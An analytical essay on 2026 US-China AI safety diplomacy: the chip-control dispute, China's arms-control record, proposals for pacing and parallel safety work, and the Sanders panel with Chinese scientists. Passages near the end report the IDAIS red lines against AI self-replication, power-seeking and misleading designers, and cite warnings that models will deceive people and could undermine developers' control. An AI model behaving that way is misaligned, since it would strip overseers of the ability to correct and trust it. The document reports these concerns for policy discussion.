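Beijing kept negotiating after Washington refused to discuss chips, which suggests that it wanted more than chips from the talks. It accepted the dialogue and the incident channel within a week of Greer's refusal. In November it went ahead with the summit three days after Washington tightened the controls, and according to Bessent it also accepted the agreement on military AI.

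McGuire could fairly reply that he recommended this policy. Before the Beijing summit, he urged Trump to keep chips out of any dialogue and to tighten export controls at the same time. He also thought Beijing was extremely unlikely to accept meaningful limits on its ability to catch up, but he never predicted that it would refuse to talk. Neither government has yet tested his view by proposing such limits.

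Beijing had other reasons to keep the meetings friendly. The two governments were negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side, and a truce in their trade war was about to expire. Chinese officials may have seen an AI dialogue that committed them to very little as a small concession in return for progress on trade. They may also hope to bring up chips later.

China's chip purchases make the bargaining claim somewhat less convincing. Chinese companies can buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, with a license, but Bessent said in November that they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own supply. If Beijing had entered the talks mainly to get American chips, one might expect Chinese companies to buy more of the chips already available. But Beijing may be holding out for better chips, or for the equipment to make them, which would be more useful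 to a country that wants to supply itself.

The talks offer even less support for the idea that Beijing is using them to slow American AI. Trump rejected new restraints at both autumn summits, and no round produced a limit on an American lab. The talks could still slow American AI indirectly, for example if American voters became more willing to support a slowdown because they believed China might join. The agreements would not show whether that was happening.

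### The American case for talking anyway

Some former American officials think the talks are worthwhile even if nothing comes of them, because the United States can learn what China is doing. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made this argument at an Asia Society event in July 2026. She said talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including what works and what fails. Without it, she said, Washington would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

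Even if McGuire is right that Beijing wants technology, American officials might still learn something from the questions its delegates ask and the experts it sends. But Chinese officials can learn from Americans in the same way, and American experts probably have more to reveal because the United States is ahead.

Singer proposes limiting what each side shares. The two countries could compare how they organize red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. They should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive information, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could make a model more dangerous. Singer also wants the American government to consult AI companies beforehand, because their engineers are best placed to recognize a trade secret, but to remember that the companies have their own interests.

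Singer agrees with McGuire that Washington should not trade chips for safety promises, but they disagree about whether China has changed. McGuire expects serious negotiations only if China falls much further behind or suffers a frightening AI crisis. Singer thinks China already takes extreme risks more seriously than it did in 2024, and cites tests by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

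The laboratory's work shows that some Chinese researchers are looking for the same dangers as American researchers. It is weaker evidence about the government, whose negotiators could still prioritize chips. But it also shows that Beijing could send people who know how to test models, so another delegation without such people would be harder to excuse than the one in Geneva.

Thorbecke argues that the talks would succeed if each government learned what the other fears about AI and how it is addressing those fears. Otherwise, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment puts it, leaders will "assume the worst" and believe the other side is neglecting safety to win. Even someone who cares only about the American lead therefore has a reason to want talks, because Washington might take unnecessary risks with its own models if it wrongly believed that Beijing was ignoring safety.

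### Chinese fears of containment

Beijing is also suspicious of the talks. Before the September meetings, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that AI safety talks could become another American attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke thinks Chinese officials worry that Washington will use AI safety as it has used "national security", to justify blacklists and export controls.

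Xi had expressed a similar worry in July. He said AI must always remain under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. He can therefore support safety in general and still reject a particular American safety proposal as an excuse to restrict China.

Beijing has reason to suspect that some Americans see the talks as a way to gain an advantage. McGuire wants Washington to hold safety talks while using "maximum pressure" to widen its lead, and Chu said openly that talking could help the United States exploit Chinese weaknesses.

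If Beijing were promoting safety talks as a trap for the United States, it would have little reason to let Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked account, describe them as a danger to China. The account's warning fits the bargaining claim better, because Chinese negotiators could ask Washington to ease the chip controls as proof that it isn't trying to hold China back.

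## China's arms-control record and the deals proposed in spite of it

Neither government has yet asked the other to accept a limit on AI development, so the official talks offer little evidence of how Beijing would respond to one. McGuire looks instead to China's record on arms control. He was the State Department's lead expert on US-Russia arms control policy during the first Trump administration.

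McGuire's argument has five steps:

1. Leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.
2. They also say that concessions to Washington weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline.
3. China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral sense that they had to prevent a catastrophe.
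4. Beijing would see any agreement that limited its AI capabilities as a form of arms control.
5. Beijing will therefore not accept such a limit, or keep to it, while it thinks it can catch up and does not fear American retaliation for cheating.

McGuire does not name the strategists, but other evidence suggests the view is common. Mark Beall's counterpart in Beijing seems to have held it, remarking in Townhall that nuclear coordination had ended badly for the Soviet Union.

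Still, a government can see arms control as a struggle and sign agreements anyway. American negotiators also tried to protect their country's advantages in talks with Moscow. McGuire's own plan is to hold talks while widening the American lead, which is roughly what the PLA strategists accuse great powers of doing.

The history in the third step is more complicated than McGuire suggests. He writes that American-Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantial before the 1962 crisis, and that the two countries signed a hotline agreement and a limited test ban within nine months of it. But both countries had stopped nuclear testing in late 1958, and the halt lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. China had its own nuclear scare in 1969, when its leaders feared a nuclear attack after fighting on the Soviet border and left Beijing. They did not take up arms control afterwards,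 so a frightening AI accident might not lead China to negotiate either.

### Four cases

China has several hundred nuclear warheads and the United States has several thousand. In November 2023 the two governments held their first nuclear arms control talks in five years, according to VOA. They never held a second round. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it was putting off further talks because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). The ministry said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024), but that China would still communicate about arms control on the basis of "mutual respect" (Asia News Network, *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US*, 2024).

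Beijing broke no promise by suspending the talks, since it had not committed to any limits. But the suspension supports McGuire's view that China is reluctant to negotiate from behind. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reaches a similar conclusion in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, which argues that China is racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating controls, and that this is the closest parallel to its behavior on AI.

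The suspension also shows how an unrelated dispute can end safety talks. China suspended military and climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the PLA did not connect the call. Kimmel warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way. But only four months after China suspended the nuclear talks, Xi agreed to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

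Nuclear testing is the hardest case for McGuire to explain. When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, it had carried out 45 tests, and the United States more than 1,000. A ban favors the country that has already learned the most from testing, so China accepted a limit that helped preserve an American advantage. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued in the 2008 book *Social States* that China gave up some relative military power mainly because it cared about its standing with other countries. China did finish a final series of tests before signing, and announced a moratorium only at the end of July 1996. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

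The United States and China disagree about whether China has kept the moratorium. In 2020 the State Department's annual compliance report raised concerns about activity and secrecy at Lop Nur, China's test site, without showing that China had set off a nuclear explosion there. In February 2026 the American government accused China of conducting a secret test in June 2020, which China denied. The head of the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time, though it could miss a very small explosion. AI has no such network, so governments would find it even harder to settle an accusation of cheating on an AI agreement.

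China's record on missile exports is worse. In November 2000 Beijing promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. In return, Washington waived sanctions over earlier Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran, and agreed to resume processing licenses to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. Less than a year later, Washington imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for sending missile parts to Pakistan, and those sanctions also blocked the launch licenses. China published export rules for missile technology in 2002, but in its compliance reports the State Department has continued to accuse Chinese companies of supplying foreign missile programs. A company's sale does not prove that the government approved it, but Beijing had promised to control such exports.

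The 2015 agreement on cyber theft had mixed results. During Xi's state visit that September, the United States and China promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets to give their companies a commercial advantage. The Obama administration had been preparing sanctions over such theft. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by groups it linked to China had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so Beijing may have had other reasons for it. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

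Kimmel calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable". It banned theft only when the purpose was commercial, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A promise not to build AI for "malicious" purposes would have the same flaw. Inspectors could at least check a limit on the number of chips in a data center by counting them.

### Does refusing limits fit a trap?

These cases support McGuire's distrust better than the idea of a trap. A trap would work only if Chinese promises persuaded the United States to restrain itself, and that did not clearly happen in any of the four cases. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, four years before China did. It had followed international guidelines on missile exports since 1987, and it said it did not steal trade secrets for American companies anyway.

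Beijing won relief from sanctions in the missile case and may have avoided them in the cyber case, which fits the bargaining claim. The missile agreement is an especially good precedent because Washington offered access to American space business in exchange for a security promise that it says Chinese companies later broke.

Beijing could not easily use arms control to trap the United States while refusing to negotiate, as it did over nuclear weapons. If Chinese strategists believe that Washington weakened the Soviet Union through arms control, they might try the same thing on the United States, but they would have to make arms control look attractive and probably accept some limits themselves. Anyone who cites China's refusal to accept limits as evidence of a plot to impose them on America needs to explain why Beijing would make its own offer so hard to believe.

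Beijing could also exploit talks by dragging them out. Kimmel describes a group of hawks who think China benefits from long negotiations because they delay changes to the status quo. Delay would help China only if Washington held something back during the talks, such as new export controls. Washington tightened export controls three days before a summit in November 2026, so the talks did not delay those controls.

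### Maximum pressure

McGuire considers three ways to make Beijing more willing to negotiate. Washington could loosen export controls and hope that China keeps its word. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Chinese leaders. Or it could tighten the controls until the American lead is so large that Beijing wants limits for its own protection. McGuire chooses the third, which he calls "maximum pressure", combined with talks that cover only safety.

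McGuire thinks tighter controls could stretch the American lead from eight months to 18 or even 24. By his estimate, China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so it relies heavily on American technology. Chinese companies get it by buying chips, smuggling them, renting them through the cloud, or using American tools to make their own. He wants to close all these routes. The November restrictions on rented computing power narrowed one of them.

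Under this plan, American negotiators would refuse to discuss chips, so Beijing could not use the talks to win any. If China later signed an agreement, fear of American retaliation would discourage cheating. But McGuire says that an agreement with China would be impossible to verify today. He expects superior American models to make Beijing fear detection, so the plan depends on future AI to solve verification, the hardest part of the problem.

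It also depends on Washington accepting limits while it is far ahead. McGuire predicts that a China far behind would welcome even modest constraints on American AI, but an American government with a two-year lead might see no reason to offer any. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes Chinese observers who think Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. If Chinese leaders share that view, a growing gap would give them more reason to build their own chips and less reason to negotiate.

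### The dispute over chips

Other experts think export controls make cooperation on safety harder. Domino Theory quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, who argues that publicly describing Chinese progress as theft "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen China's drive to acquire AI capabilities because they deepen the dependence that motivates it.

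Domino Theory reports that Anthropic sides with McGuire. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products with less testing, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Bessent has argued more simply that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were ahead.

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. He debated McGuire in the Council's 2026 podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Mallaby argued that in 2022 the Biden administration had to choose between trying to keep powerful AI from China and working with China to keep it from terrorists and rogue states. He said the administration chose the first,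 and so made an enemy of the country whose help it needed for the second.

McGuire replied that the administration had considered working with China and decided against it. Officials thought managing AI jointly would be much riskier than keeping a large American lead, and they did not expect Beijing to cooperate in good faith. Mallaby accepted that China's history had made it more enthusiastic about technology than afraid of it. But on a recent trip there, he had found academics and company leaders debating how to keep AI models in line with human intentions, and he thought Washington was wrong to assume that nobody in China would discuss safety.

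Neither side has been proved right so far. Triolo's argument might have led readers to expect the November restrictions to derail the talks, but Xi still met Trump. The controls have been in place since 2022 and have not produced the serious negotiations over limits that McGuire hopes for, though he would say that loopholes have kept the pressure too low.

Mallaby's trade would be the easiest for Beijing to exploit. China could keep the chips after abandoning its promises, whereas in 2001 Washington could still withhold the launch licenses it had offered. Washington could reduce the risk by letting Chinese companies rent computing power instead of buying chips. McGuire said on the podcast that an American cloud provider could in principle cut off a customer at once, while a ban on chip exports takes years to have its full effect. He now regards cloud access as a loophole, but it would be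 a safer reward than chips because Washington could take it back. Providers would still have to identify their Chinese customers, some of whom disguise who they are.

### Threatening restrictions to get a mutual slowdown

Salib and Goldstein argue that the United States should be ready to throttle Chinese AI development, and should use that threat to persuade Beijing to accept a pacing agreement under which both countries would slow down.

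The threat of throttling gives China a reason to agree to a mutual slowdown. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and throttling cuts Chinese progress to half speed while American labs continue as normal. After six months the lead would grow to 11 months. If both countries slowed down equally instead, it would stay at eight. China would still be in second place, which Salib and Goldstein say it will not accept permanently, but it would be better off than if it had refused.

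Beijing would gain nothing by talking alone, because the threat would remain until China agreed to slow down. Washington could also carry out the threat if China cheated. But the threat gives Beijing a reason to agree only if it expects Washington to hold back afterwards. This makes the proposal hard to combine with McGuire's. If Washington has already imposed every restriction it can, it has nothing left to threaten and can only offer to lift some restrictions, which is close to the trade of chips for safety that McGuire rejects. The deal would also require American labs to slow down, and Trump has refused to ask them to.

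### Exploring pacing first

Ten days before the September talks in New York, a liberal think tank in Washington made a more cautious proposal. In the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz urged American officials to ask outright whether China was open to slowing AI development in response to serious dangers. They proposed five results for the two governments to work toward:

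- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify pacing
- a working group with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on aligning and controlling AI
- a statement by Trump and Xi about loss of control

The proposal relies on Beijing's self-interest rather than on trust. Conner and colleagues argue that the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that an AI system causing chaos across the country could threaten its rule. They suspect Beijing fears an American model more than a Chinese one because it believes it controls its own labs.

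The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which wanted the talks to distinguish such threats from ordinary technological competition. CCTV also wanted Washington to prove that any rules would bind American companies. The Chinese government could make both demands because it plans to cheat or because it fears the rules would apply only to China.

Under this proposal, nobody would slow down until the governments had agreed on what counted as a threat and how to respond, so Beijing could not win American restraint just by attending meetings. The definition of a threat could still favor China. If it depended on what a model can do, American labs would probably reach the threshold and have to slow down first. Washington would need assurance that Chinese labs would do the same when they reached it.

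The Center for American Progress argues that American labs should publish their research on alignment and control even if China publishes nothing. It says safer Chinese models would protect Americans too, especially since anyone can download many of them. The risk is that some safety research also makes models more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, helped make chatbots better behaved and far more popular.

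Bessent had dismissed a pause two days before the proposal appeared, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The two governments later agreed on a channel for AI incidents that resembles the red phone but announced no work on pacing.

### Safety work in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes doing without an agreement. Each country would take the precautions it considers necessary for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two would meet to compare dangers and ways of testing for them. Sheehan calls this "AI safety in parallel". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons worked in much the same way, since neither country made its decision to keep humans in control depend on the other's.

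Under this approach, American precautions would not rest on Chinese promises, so China could not weaken the United States by breaking them. Sheehan would also refuse to trade chips for safety, and says Washington should walk away if that is all Chinese officials want. Similarly, MacCarthy and Schonander do not want Washington to use the talks to make China restrict its open models, because Beijing would see that as a backdoor attempt to hold it back.

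The remaining danger is that American experts would give away something useful. Sheehan asks whether a technique does much more for safety than for capability. He would probably share, even with an adversary, one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Such sharing has some precedent. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, McGuire recalled that Washington quietly cooperated with Moscow during the Cold War on permissive action links, the coded locks that stop a thief or rogue officer from using a nuclear weapon. The two sides could share that technology because each was safer if the other's weapons were secure.

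Even modest talks may disappoint. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six participants in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate 12 possible topics for cooperation. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials saw a better-than-even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about almost everything. Kimmel found most of the respondents through professional contacts, so the survey is only a rough guide, but it suggests that people who have negotiated with Beijing expect less progress than those who have taken part in unofficial talks.

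Parallel work suits precautions that a country would want to take alone, such as testing whether a model can help design a pathogen. It suits pacing much less well, because a lab that slows down by itself is the only one to lose time, while its competitors share the benefit of greater safety. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. If AI became dangerous enough to require a long slowdown, the two governments would again need an agreement that each could verify or trust the other to keep.

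## Chinese scientists who warn about AI, and whom they speak for

The two Chinese speakers on Senator Bernie Sanders's panel, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, often take part in unofficial talks on AI safety, and both advise the Chinese government. Xue studies science and technology policy at Tsinghua University, and Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Sanders held the panel at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. Xue and Zeng joined by video, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The other speakers were Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

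### What Xue and Zeng said

Sanders asked whether scientists exaggerate when they warn that AI could wipe out humanity. Zeng did not think so. He said "we should stop superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) because nobody yet has a practical way to keep it safe, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He added that he, Xue and Tegmark had backed a public statement on the subject, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Without singling out the United States, its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

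Zeng also cited results by the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to argue that nobody may ever be able to build AI that is provably 100% safe. Those results show that no single method can settle every case, but someone might still prove a particular system safe. If Zeng were right, a ban that lasted until AI was proven safe would never end. But he asked only that developers "maximize the level of safety" before moving on to more capable systems.

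Zeng was more hopeful than Krueger, who thought superintelligence would probably push people aside much as people have pushed aside other species. He replied that AI learns both good and evil from human data, and that a better design might make it "super altruistic". Zeng said he was not against powerful AI.

Xue said international cooperation on AI was failing partly because of a "pacing problem", meaning that technology changes faster than governments can respond. He did not propose pacing AI development or discuss superintelligence. He also wanted to correct the "inaccurate narrative" that China and the United States are in an AI race. He argued that companies everywhere are competing to build safe and reliable models, and that a newcomer could overtake today's leaders. He suggested that scientists from both countries work together on safety standards and protocols, and that both governments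 help poorer countries gain access to AI.

Neither man asked the United States alone to slow down, and neither mentioned chip controls or data centers. Krueger called most bluntly for a stop, and he complained that Washington had never asked China and other countries to stop together.

Xue's remark about the race could still help Beijing, because Americans who don't believe in a race have less reason to reject limits. It also fits poorly with the Chinese government's 2017 plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, which Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Anatomy of a Psy-op* cites as evidence of Beijing's ambitions. But Xue made his argument in public, to an audience that could reject it.

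### The case against them

Critics objected before the panel had met. Fox News (2026) pointed out that Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance backed by the Ministry of Science and Technology. Zeng is also a member of that committee. Xue is also a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute.

Sam Lyman, who wrote the institute's report on foreign influence, adds that both men often appear in Chinese state media. By Lyman's count, China Daily and Global Times featured Xue at least six times in 2024 and 2025, and Global Times has published Zeng's views on AI at least four times since 2023. In a China Daily article in November 2022, Zeng opposed "the building of exclusive groups" and used Xi Jinping's slogan about a shared future for mankind.

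The count alone proves little, because a prominent Chinese academic would find it hard to avoid state media. The 2022 article is stronger evidence, since in it Zeng defends Beijing's position in the government's own words. But it came out a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can hardly have been part of a campaign against the AI boom that followed.

Lyman's other evidence is Xue's view of American chip controls. In February 2025 the state broadcaster CGTN interviewed Xue about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had impressed people by needing so little computing power. Xue said the controls had driven Chinese companies to innovate, according to CGTN's *DeepSeek shows how innovation can outpace raw computing power, says expert* (2025). CGTN's summary of the interview adds that this showed the controls to be "counterproductive". Lyman attributes that word to Xue, but it appears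 only in the summary.

Lyman then claims that Xue repeated this position two months later "on a US Senate platform". The panel actually took place 14 months after the interview, and Xue did not mention chips there. The claim is Lyman's most direct link between the panel and a policy Beijing wants Washington to change. Without it, the remaining evidence is that Xue criticized chip controls on Chinese television and later talked about safety in Washington.

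Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the panel to asking the late Venezuelan president Hugo Chávez for economic advice, Domino Theory reports. He mainly argued that only the United States should set the global standard for AI safety. That argument would also apply to British or French scientists, and it doesn't depend on whether Xue and Zeng were sincere. Less than five months later, Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other about AI incidents.

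The Washington Post's editorial board titled its criticism "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". It noted that the two Chinese academics had argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. Beijing wants the UN to take the lead, so the two men were close to official policy on this point. But Xue had listed the UN's efforts among those that were "not very effective" so far.

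Other critics made the orchestration claim. Lyman called the event "such an obvious psyop" (psychological operation), according to WIRED's *China Didn't Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. In May, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* suggested that Beijing appeared to be using Sanders to campaign against American data centers. The panel is poor evidence for that, because Sanders had introduced his data center bill a month earlier and the Chinese speakers did not discuss data centers.

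In a letter his office published in June, Republican Senator Tom Cotton repeated the accusation, writing that two of the four panelists were "Chinese government affiliates". Cotton took the phrase from Lyman's report, which he cited in a footnote, so he and Lyman count as one source for the accusation.

### Can a government adviser speak freely?

Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American and Chinese scientists could sit down together too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). The comparison is fair but limited, because Trump knew that Xi spoke for the Chinese government, while an audience at the Capitol might have taken Xue and Zeng for independent academics. Sanders did introduce both as members of a national expert committee, but he did not mention that Xue was a State Council counsellor.

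Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gave WIRED a stronger answer. He said the most prominent Chinese AI experts are "the very people" who would be advising the government, so anyone who wants to hear from influential people in China will end up inviting government advisers. Chan is connected to the case because Xue is a nonresident fellow at Brookings.

Chan's point explains why Sanders would want such guests, but not how freely they could speak. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman who criticized the panel, noted that China had just kept the founders of the start-up Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Beijing could probably also have stopped Xue and Zeng from appearing by video, so it at least tolerated their participation. The claim that Beijing orchestrated their appearance requires further evidence, such as an instruction to appear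 or a script, and none of the critics produced any.

The panel was also an easy test, because nobody asked either man about censorship or surveillance in China, subjects on which an honest answer could have gotten him into trouble. Xue mildly criticized China's system for regulating AI, admitting that it "still has weaknesses and problems here and there".

On superintelligence, though, Xue and Zeng have gone further than their government. Chinese officials say that AI must remain under human control but have not called for a ban. Both men signed a statement demanding one, which an adviser who only repeated official positions would have had no reason to do. Beijing may find it useful for scholars to make demands that it will not make itself. But if agreeing with Beijing and going beyond it both count as evidence of control, nothing either man says could count against the accusation.

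On 11 May, after the panel, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* urged Trump and Xi to let scientists agree on dangerous behavior that AI must never show, and to work toward a treaty banning superintelligence. Such a treaty would bind China as well. On 3 September Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban and repeated his demand for a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). An American law would not stop a lab in China, so it could produce the one-sided slowdown that his critics fear. Zeng had spoken of stopping superintelligence in general, and did not suggest that America go first.

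### The record since 2023

Zeng and another Chinese scientist, Zhang Ya-Qin, were already warning about AI in 2023, so they probably weren't doing it only to influence the American debate of 2026. In May 2023 they signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang is a former president of the technology company Baidu. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also signed the statement.

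That October, Zhang helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings. The other founders were Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist; Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal; and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio both won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for the London meeting, on Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

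| Meeting | What the signatories proposed | Some of the Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and regulation to prevent unacceptable risks | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines and registration of the most powerful models | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Zeng, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety assurances and research on verification | Yao, Xue, Zeng, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI |
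| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests and red lines that others can verify | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Zhu Yibo of StepFun |
| London, April 2026 | Tests before release, and delays for models that could enable serious attacks | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

The Beijing statement, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives in full, is the most specific about what AI should never do. Its signatories agreed that no AI system should:

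- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

They also wanted each government to register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. Both developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A country whose rules failed an international audit could lose access to foreign markets.

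The same rules would bind labs in both countries, but might not burden them equally. If governments set the threshold for registration by computing power, more American than Chinese training runs would probably reach it, because American companies have far more chips. But the London proposals could be harder on Chinese companies, because several leading ones release models that anyone can download. The signatories considered testing and delay especially important for such models, because a developer cannot recall them after release.

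The scientists' calls for outside audits and verification are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the talks are a trap. Inspectors would make it harder for Chinese labs to keep working in secret, so a scientist helping to set such a trap would have reason to leave inspections out of the proposals. But nobody has agreed to carry out these audits, so they don't yet constrain China, and Beijing might reject them if another government proposed them seriously.

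Yao may have more influence in China than either of Sanders's guests. In a report on the Venice statement, Tobin writes that Yao's course at Tsinghua has trained founders of many leading Chinese technology companies. Sanders quoted one of Yao's warnings to the panel: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." At a meeting on AI deception in Shanghai a year earlier, Yao and the other signatories stated that some systems could already undermine their developers' attempts to control them.

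### What they say in Chinese

The available evidence suggests that Chinese scientists who warn Americans about AI also warn officials and companies in China. IDAIS published its statements in Chinese as well as English, and after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials and company executives. They would look much more like part of a strategy if they had told Chinese officials and labs to hurry while warning Americans.

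Readers can compare the English and Chinese versions of the London statement directly, because Zhang's institute at Tsinghua put both in full on its website (Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026)). The Chinese version keeps the most demanding proposals, including a legal agreement on testing and delayed release instead of voluntary promises alone. It also says that China and the United States have a special responsibility to coordinate, and warns that people could lose control of increasingly autonomous AI.

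The English version puts the stakes at "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese version puts them at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference is probably a translation error, and it hardly makes the warning milder for Chinese readers.

Xue's institute also published an English version of his answers to Sanders, Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). In the transcript, Xue calls AI a change that people must learn to "cope with", but the institute's version uses "embrace". The difference may only mean that he departed from his notes. The institute kept his remarks about the race and working together on safety, and it headlined a related news item with the scholars' warning of "existential AI risks".

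The London statement deals mainly with terrorists and criminals, whom Beijing has its own reasons to fear. A warning about the ambitions of Chinese labs would be harder to deliver at home. The Beijing and Shanghai statements come closer to such a warning because they cover systems that improve themselves or deceive their developers, and because their signers include people who would have to work under the limits. Zhang Peng runs Zhipu AI, Li Hang led research at ByteDance, and Zhu Yibo co-founded StepFun, and all three companies develop AI models. Even so, public statements and organized meetings show only part of what advisers tell a government, and Xue or Zeng could give officials different advice in private, as an American adviser could.

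Chinese researchers have also worked on the problems these statements describe. In the six months before May 2024, they published nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, including work on tests for whether a model seeks power, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The researchers could have spent that time making models more capable, so this work is better evidence of real concern than signing a statement.

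### Has Beijing listened?

Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the red lines in Beijing in March 2024, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described the officials' attendance as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". But the account of their enthusiasm comes from the organizers' side, and officials can easily be polite about a proposal that commits them to nothing. Two months later, China sent no technical experts to the Geneva talks.

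Chinese policy did move toward what the scientists wanted on nuclear weapons. Zeng told the panel that he had warned about letting AI control nuclear weapons when he briefed the UN Security Council three years earlier. But he can't take much credit for the agreement Xi and Biden reached in 2024, since scientists around the world had given the same warning for years and the US government wanted the agreement too.

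Xue and Zeng have had more influence on Chinese regulation. Their expert committee drew up the principles that came before China's AI rules, and Xue helped persuade a group of Chinese companies to sign updated safety commitments in 2025, though these are voluntary. When Sanders asked what China was doing about AI's risks, Xue mentioned laws on privacy, data and cybersecurity and rules for generative AI. Zeng later cited new rules to protect children from chatbots that act like people. Neither named a Chinese rule that would stop a lab from training a more dangerous model.

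That gap weakens any claim that China has already accepted the limits its scientists propose, but it is weaker evidence about whether the scientists are sincere. American labs have not adopted the limits either, even though Bengio signed all five statements and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the ones from Venice and Shanghai. Few people would conclude from this that Bengio and Bowman were insincere.

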